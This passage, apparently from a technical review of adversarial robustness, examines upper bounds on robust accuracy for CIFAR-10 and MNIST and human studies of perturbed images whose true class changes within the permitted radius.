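To bound robust accuracy, they assign each point to the class with the highest blurred density and count every point within ε of a boundary between classes as a failure. At points farther from a boundary, they count only the probability of the less likely classes as failure. On Moons, the upper bound is 85.72%, and a network with certified training reached 84.24%. On CIFAR-10 at an L∞ radius of 2/255, the upper bound is 67.49%. Their own network reached 60.12%, and they report that the best certified accuracy published by 2023 was 62.84%.

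The measured distances allow 100% on CIFAR-10's training images at this radius, since half the minimum distance is 27/255. Most of the difference comes from how Zhang and Sun obtain the densities. For Moons, they know the formula that generates the data. For CIFAR-10, they use kernel density estimation, which replaces each image with a cloud of probability and adds up the clouds. If the clouds are wide enough, those from different classes overlap even when the images are far apart.

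If we replace the cat at 0.2 and the dog at 0.6 from the earlier example with Gaussian clouds of standard deviation 0.02, the clouds barely overlap and the Bayes error is practically zero. With a standard deviation of 0.2, the error is 16%. The data are the same in both cases, so the result depends on the chosen width.

We can check this on CIFAR-10 by applying Zhang and Sun's formula to the training images without the clouds. Blurring turns each image into a box that extends two steps in each direction. Images of different classes differ by at least 54 steps in some pixel value, so their boxes stay at least 50 steps apart. No point is then near a boundary between classes, and the upper bound is 100%. The whole estimated loss of 32.5 percentage points therefore depends on the clouds, and we cannot determine from the distances between training images how well the clouds describe unseen photographs.

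The formula can also be too strict when the densities are known. Suppose class A is uniform from 0 to 0.4, class B is uniform from 0.6 to 1, and ε is 0.1. A boundary at 0.5 gives a robust accuracy of 100%, since only the inputs at exactly 0.4 and 0.6 can reach it. But blurring extends each class to 0.5 and puts 6.25% of its probability within 0.1 of the boundary, so the formula gives an upper bound of 93.75%. The bound is too low because the formula in effect moves each input twice, first at random through the blurring and then through the attack.

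Zhang and Sun anticipate the objection that real datasets are well separated. They reply that photographs lose information and that people disagreed about more than a third of the images in CIFAR-10H. But an image counts toward that third even if only one annotator dissented. The best ordinary network in Bunzel's comparison labels 99.5% of CIFAR-10's test images correctly, which suggests a Bayes error of no more than about 0.5% for the benchmark's labels. Zhang and Sun's estimates of the Bayes error for CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST are between 3.1% and 5.2%.

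The certified L2 results of Hu and colleagues are compatible with the 67.49% bound. Their certificates at an L2 radius of 108/255 also cover L∞ perturbations up to about 1.9/255, which is almost the radius that Zhang and Sun use. The best certified accuracy at that L2 radius is 55.8%, below the bound.

Results under attack are much harder to reconcile with Zhang and Sun's bound of 67.49% at 2/255. They derive the bound from only the data and the perturbation radius, so it should hold for every classifier, with or without a certificate. Yet the most robust network in Bunzel's comparison keeps 75.28% accuracy under attack at 8/255, and its accuracy at 2/255 can only be the same or higher. For the bound to hold, the attacks would have to miss adversarial examples within 2/255 for at least 7.8% of the test images, despite searching a region four times as wide in every pixel. A certified accuracy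 clearly above 67.49% at 2/255 would refute the bound without relying on the strength of any attack.

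## Images whose true class changes within the permitted perturbation

Robust accuracy measures correctness only if no permitted perturbation changes what an image shows. Distances between dataset images cannot confirm this, because a permitted perturbation may produce an image that is not in the dataset but that people would assign to a different class.

Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, define the distance that matters here as

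ε*(x) = the smallest ‖Δ‖ for which people would assign x + Δ to a different class.

ε*(x) is the distance from an image x to the nearest image that people assign to a different class, leaving out images in which they see no class at all. If the dataset's labels agree with people's, ε*(x) is at most the out-of-class distance d(x), because people also assign the nearest out-of-class example to a different class. But ε*(x) can be far smaller than d(x). A classifier that is correct at x and has a robust radius above ε*(x) mislabels the nearest image of a different class, because it gives that image the same label as x. The limit on the radius is the full distance ε*(x), rather than half of it, because the classifier need not be robust at the second image.

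Closing the two loops of a white-on-black MNIST 3 with grey strokes of brightness 0.4 makes it look like an 8 and changes no pixel by more than 0.4. The 8s in the dataset have nearly white strokes, so the L∞ distance from the 3 to the nearest of them is close to 1. Half that distance is close to 0.5, so the dataset distance permits a radius of 0.45, at which a robust classifier has to classify the altered image as a 3. Rounding every pixel to black or white leads to the same label because it erases the grey strokes. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2019) shows a 1 and a 4 that become identical after rounding.

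### Changing the class of MNIST digits

Jacobsen, Tramèr and their three co-authors ran this experiment in 2019 and extended it in 2020. For each test digit, they rotated training digits of other classes by up to 20 degrees, shifted them by up to 6 pixels, sheared them by up to 20% and resized them by up to 50%, then searched the results for a close match. For L∞ perturbations, they then moved every pixel of the test digit towards the match by at most ε, which was 0.3 in the first study and 0.3 or 0.4 in the second.

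They also used L0, which counts the changed pixels, however large each change is. For L0, they grouped the pixels that differed strongly from the match into clusters, copied different combinations of clusters into the test digit, and used an image generator to pick the result that looked most like the new class. Successful changes altered 25.9 of the 784 pixels on average. For the second study, one of the researchers also edited 50 test digits by hand in a program that enforced the limit on each pixel.

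Tramèr and colleagues had forty people each label 100 digits, half of them unmodified. They counted a change as successful if at least 70% of the raters agreed on a new label. The table gives the success rates they reported.

| Permitted change | Made by the algorithm | Made by hand |
|---|---|---|
| L0, about 25 pixels | 55% | not reported |
| L∞, ε = 0.3 | 21% | 26% |
| L∞, ε = 0.4 | 37% | 88% |

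The 55% and 21% may be slightly too high. Jacobsen and colleagues report 48 and 14 successes out of 100 for the same attacks in their text. For the L0 attack, people kept the old label on 34 images and reached no consensus on 18, which leaves 48 successes. The higher figures probably include every image whose most common answer changed, even without a 70% majority.

For 95% of MNIST images, half the distance to the nearest image of another class is at least 0.490, which is larger than both L∞ radii. The training set has no conflicting pairs at 0.3, and at most about 5% of its images can be in one at 0.4. Yet a classifier that labelled every image as people do would change its answer on 88% of the hand-edited digits at 0.4. Each change would count as an error on the benchmark, so the classifier's robust accuracy would be at most about 12%. At 0.3 it would be at most about 74%. These figures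 come from only 50 digits, so either could be off by about ten percentage points.

### Models that keep the old label

On the digits whose class had changed at 0.3, an ordinary network agreed with the raters 33% of the time, and a network adversarially trained at 0.3 never did. At 0.4, the ordinary network agreed 51% of the time and the adversarially trained one 16%. Binary-ABS, a robust model that works on black-and-white versions of the digits, agreed 0% of the time at 0.3 and 8% at 0.4.

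The comparison at 0.3 uses only 21 digits, so 33% is seven digits. In the 2019 study, the ordinary network also scored 0% at this radius, so the difference depends on which ordinary network is used. A better-supported result is that, among the networks Tramèr and colleagues trained at radii from 0 to 0.4, those trained at larger radii agreed with people less often on the changed digits.

Rauter, Nocker and colleagues (2023), in *On the Effect of Adversarial Training Against Invariance-based Adversarial Examples*, found the same effect on 100 hand-edited digits. Adversarial training at 0.3 lowered a network's agreement with people from 80.0% to 57.9% but raised its robust accuracy from zero to 88.9%. They then asked ten people to label 500 digits that the algorithm had altered, and added these to the adversarial training. This raised agreement on the hand-edited digits to 71.0% but lowered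 robust accuracy to 79.0%.

A valid certificate does not prevent this failure. A network that Zhang, Chen and colleagues published in 2019 has a certified accuracy of 87% on MNIST at a radius of 0.4. Tramèr and colleagues tested it on 100 digits that the algorithm had altered at this radius. The network kept the original label 96% of the time but agreed with people only 63% of the time. On the hand-edited digits, it agreed with people only 12% of the time. The certificate correctly guarantees that the label stays the same, but the original label is wrong for most of the hand-edited digits.

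### Why ordinary test accuracy stays high

A classifier with this fault can still do well on ordinary test images. Tramèr and colleagues use a small model to explain why. In one version, each input has two values. The first is +1/2 or −1/2, and its sign is the true class. The second is +1 or −1, and its sign matches the first value's sign in 99% of the collected data.

A classifier that uses only the second value has a robust accuracy of 99% at an L∞ radius of 0.99. But changing the first value by slightly more than 1/2 changes the true class without changing the classifier's prediction. In a sample where the two values always have the same sign, examples of different classes are 2 apart. Half that distance is 1, which is twice the radius beyond which the true class can change.

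MNIST has similar shortcuts. The number of pixels brighter than 1/2 helps predict whether a digit is an 8, even after perturbations of 0.4, but it has little to do with what makes a digit an 8. Collecting more digits from the same source might never expose this shortcut, because MNIST digits are centred, upright and almost black and white.

Tramèr and colleagues rotated and shifted the digits during adversarial training, which makes such shortcuts less reliable. The networks agreed with people more often, but those trained at large radii still agreed with them less often than an ordinary network did.

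### People and attacked CIFAR-10 images

According to Tramèr and colleagues, Sharif and co-authors showed in 2018 that L∞ perturbations of 25/255 can reliably fool human labellers on CIFAR-10. An image's true class can therefore change within a radius of 27/255, even though the training images have no conflicts below that radius.

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, looked for changes in true class within the usual perturbation limit of 8/255. Their best network mislabelled 2,629 of the 10,000 test images under AutoAttack. Three members of the team labelled these attacked images without a time limit, then labelled the originals. GPT-4 also labelled the attacked versions. The team estimated average human accuracy at 90.46%, assuming that people would label the other 7,371 attacked images correctly.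 On the same assumption, GPT-4 would score 85.31%.

The raters would have made some of their errors without the attack. An average of 90.46% means that they got about 64% of the 2,629 images right. Bartoldson and colleagues report that accuracy was 25% lower on the attacked images than on the originals. The raters must therefore have misread 11% of the originals if the 25% is a difference in percentage points, or 15% if it is a proportion. Such errors account for three or four of the 9.5 percentage points between the average and 100%.

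Not every human error involved a new class. Bartoldson and colleagues treated an attacked image as valid if two of the four raters (three people and GPT-4) named the original class, or if one person did so with high confidence. By this rule, 727 images were invalid. For about 280 of them (39%), the network and most of the people gave the same wrong answer. The rest showed no clear object. The evidence for an outright change of class therefore covers about 3% of the test set. Excluding all 727 images raises the network's robust accuracy from 73.71% to 79.49%.

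Bartoldson and colleagues see the plateau in their scaling trend, described earlier, as support for the human figure. They convert the predicted loss to accuracy with a straight line:

accuracy = 1.2575 − 0.7496 × loss.

With unlimited computation and perfect generated images, one version of the trend levels off at a loss of 0.48 and another at 0.52. On the line, these losses correspond to accuracies of 89.8% and 86.8%, so the close match with the human figure depends partly on which version is used.

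Their conclusion that perfect robustness on this benchmark is impossible holds only for classifiers that label attacked images as people do. The network that Yang and colleagues trained on the test images kept 99.99% accuracy under attack at almost the same radius, and it could do so by keeping the original label on images that people would label differently after the attack.

For a classifier that agrees with people, 90.46% is a rough estimate of the highest robust accuracy possible. The attack targeted the network, and one aimed at human perception might change the class of more images. But the raters had no special training and might improve with practice.

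No independent group appears to have repeated the measurement. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (2025) offers informal support. It describes a lecture audience who saw two images attacked at 8/255. Most of the audience mistook a house for a road and a sea for a mountain, which were the classes the attack targeted. They had only a few classes to choose from, and two selected images cannot show how often this happens.

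In *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025), participants identified perturbed images more than 80% of the time at a radius of 8/255. Noticing a perturbation is much easier than being misled by it, so this result does not show that the images' true class had changed.

### Larger photographs

In *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023) measured how often perturbations changed the class people saw in images from nine ImageNet animal categories. They used adversarially trained networks to compute perturbations with an L2 size of up to 30, showed each perturbed image for a fifth of a second, and asked online participants to pick one of the nine categories. About 90% of the answers no longer matched the original class. When the perturbation aimed at a particular class, participants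 chose that class 60% of the time, compared with 11% for guessing.

The brief display does not seem to explain the result, since display times from 100 to 800 milliseconds gave similar effects. Perturbations of the same size from an ordinary network barely affected people. This differs from the finding in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (2018) that perturbations computed on neural networks can bias the choices of people who have little time to look.

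An L2 perturbation of size 30 is large for a robustness test. Each image has 150,528 values, so it corresponds to a typical change of about 20/255 per value. But Gaziv and colleagues note that it is well below the usual distance between two natural images. They also found that moving each image the same distance towards a random photograph of the target class had no effect on people's answers. A dataset distance is the distance to an existing photograph, and the nearest change of class can lie in a different direction.

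Other large perturbations leave the class intact. In *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025), six people labelled images made by laying geometric patterns over photographs from ten ImageNet classes. Their accuracy stayed above 93% at every level of difficulty, while several networks did much worse. The patterns were not designed to imitate another class, so this result is compatible with that of Gaziv and colleagues.

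Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, compared people with robust networks without using a perturbation radius. They generated 1,008 images on which two of four robust ImageNet networks confidently disagreed, and asked 60 people to choose between the two networks' answers. Each of the four networks matched people about half the time. The average had to be half because every human answer agreed with exactly one of the two networks, so the result shows only that none of the four was clearly closer to people than the others. A fairer test used 17 other robust networks that played no part in making the images. These matched individual participants 67.3% of the time on average, while two participants matched each other 81.3% of the time.

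Networks can also keep predicting an image's original label after the image has become unrecognisable. In *A New Kind of Adversarial Example*, Borji (2026) enlarged perturbations while keeping a network's correct prediction unchanged. On CIFAR-10, the accuracy of a separate recognition model fell to about 49%, and a pilot with five people gave a similar result. Adversarial training did not make these images harder to find. However, an unrecognisable image has no new class, so it is unclear what label the network should have given.

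### Why pixel norms and visual similarity part company

A norm adds up pixel changes without regard to what they depict. Jacobsen and colleagues illustrate this with an ImageNet photograph labelled "tennis ball". One perturbation with an L2 size of 24.3 is nearly invisible, while a slightly smaller one, at 23.2, removes the ball and leaves a strawberry. The example is imperfect because the original photograph already contained both objects.

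At a resolution of 224 × 224, an L2 perturbation of 24.3 spread evenly over the image changes each value by about 16/255. A perturbation of 23.2 can instead change every value in a 27 × 27 patch by 0.5, which is enough to erase a small object that covers 1.4% of the image. An L2 radius of 24 is therefore too large for a photograph whose subject is small, even though some perturbations of that size are harmless.

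One remedy would be a distance that matches human judgement. Tramèr and colleagues call a distance aligned if, for every image x, all images of x's class are closer to x than any image of another class, and they prove that constructing such a distance is as hard as perfect classification. Given an aligned distance, one could classify every new image correctly by storing one example of each class and choosing the label of the nearest example. A perfect classifier also yields an aligned distance, which is 0 between images with the same label and 1 between all others.

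### Distances between learned features

A less ambitious approach is to measure distance between features, the internal values φ(x) that a trained network computes from an image x. These distances helped find near-copies in CIFAR-10, but they are weaker evidence that classes are separate, because training pushes differently labelled images apart in feature space. A network can even separate classes whose labels were assigned at random, by memorising the labels.

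Separation between features guarantees robustness to pixel changes only if φ has a known Lipschitz constant K. Two images whose features are D apart are then at least D/K apart in pixel space, and a classifier that tolerates feature changes below D/2 tolerates pixel changes below D/(2K). If D is 10, this pixel bound is 1 for K = 5 and 0.01 for K = 500. K can be very large for ordinary networks, as the ResNet-56 example near the start suggests.

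Feature distances can limit every classifier's robustness only if they give an upper bound on pixel distances. Suppose the distance between two images' features is always at least k times their distance in pixels, for some k above zero. Two images of different classes whose features are D apart are then at most D/k apart in pixels, and no classifier can be correct on both and robust beyond D/(2k). But most networks discard information when they compute features, so no k above zero works. Two images can then have identical features but be far apart in pixels, and a different classifier could label both correctly and robustly.
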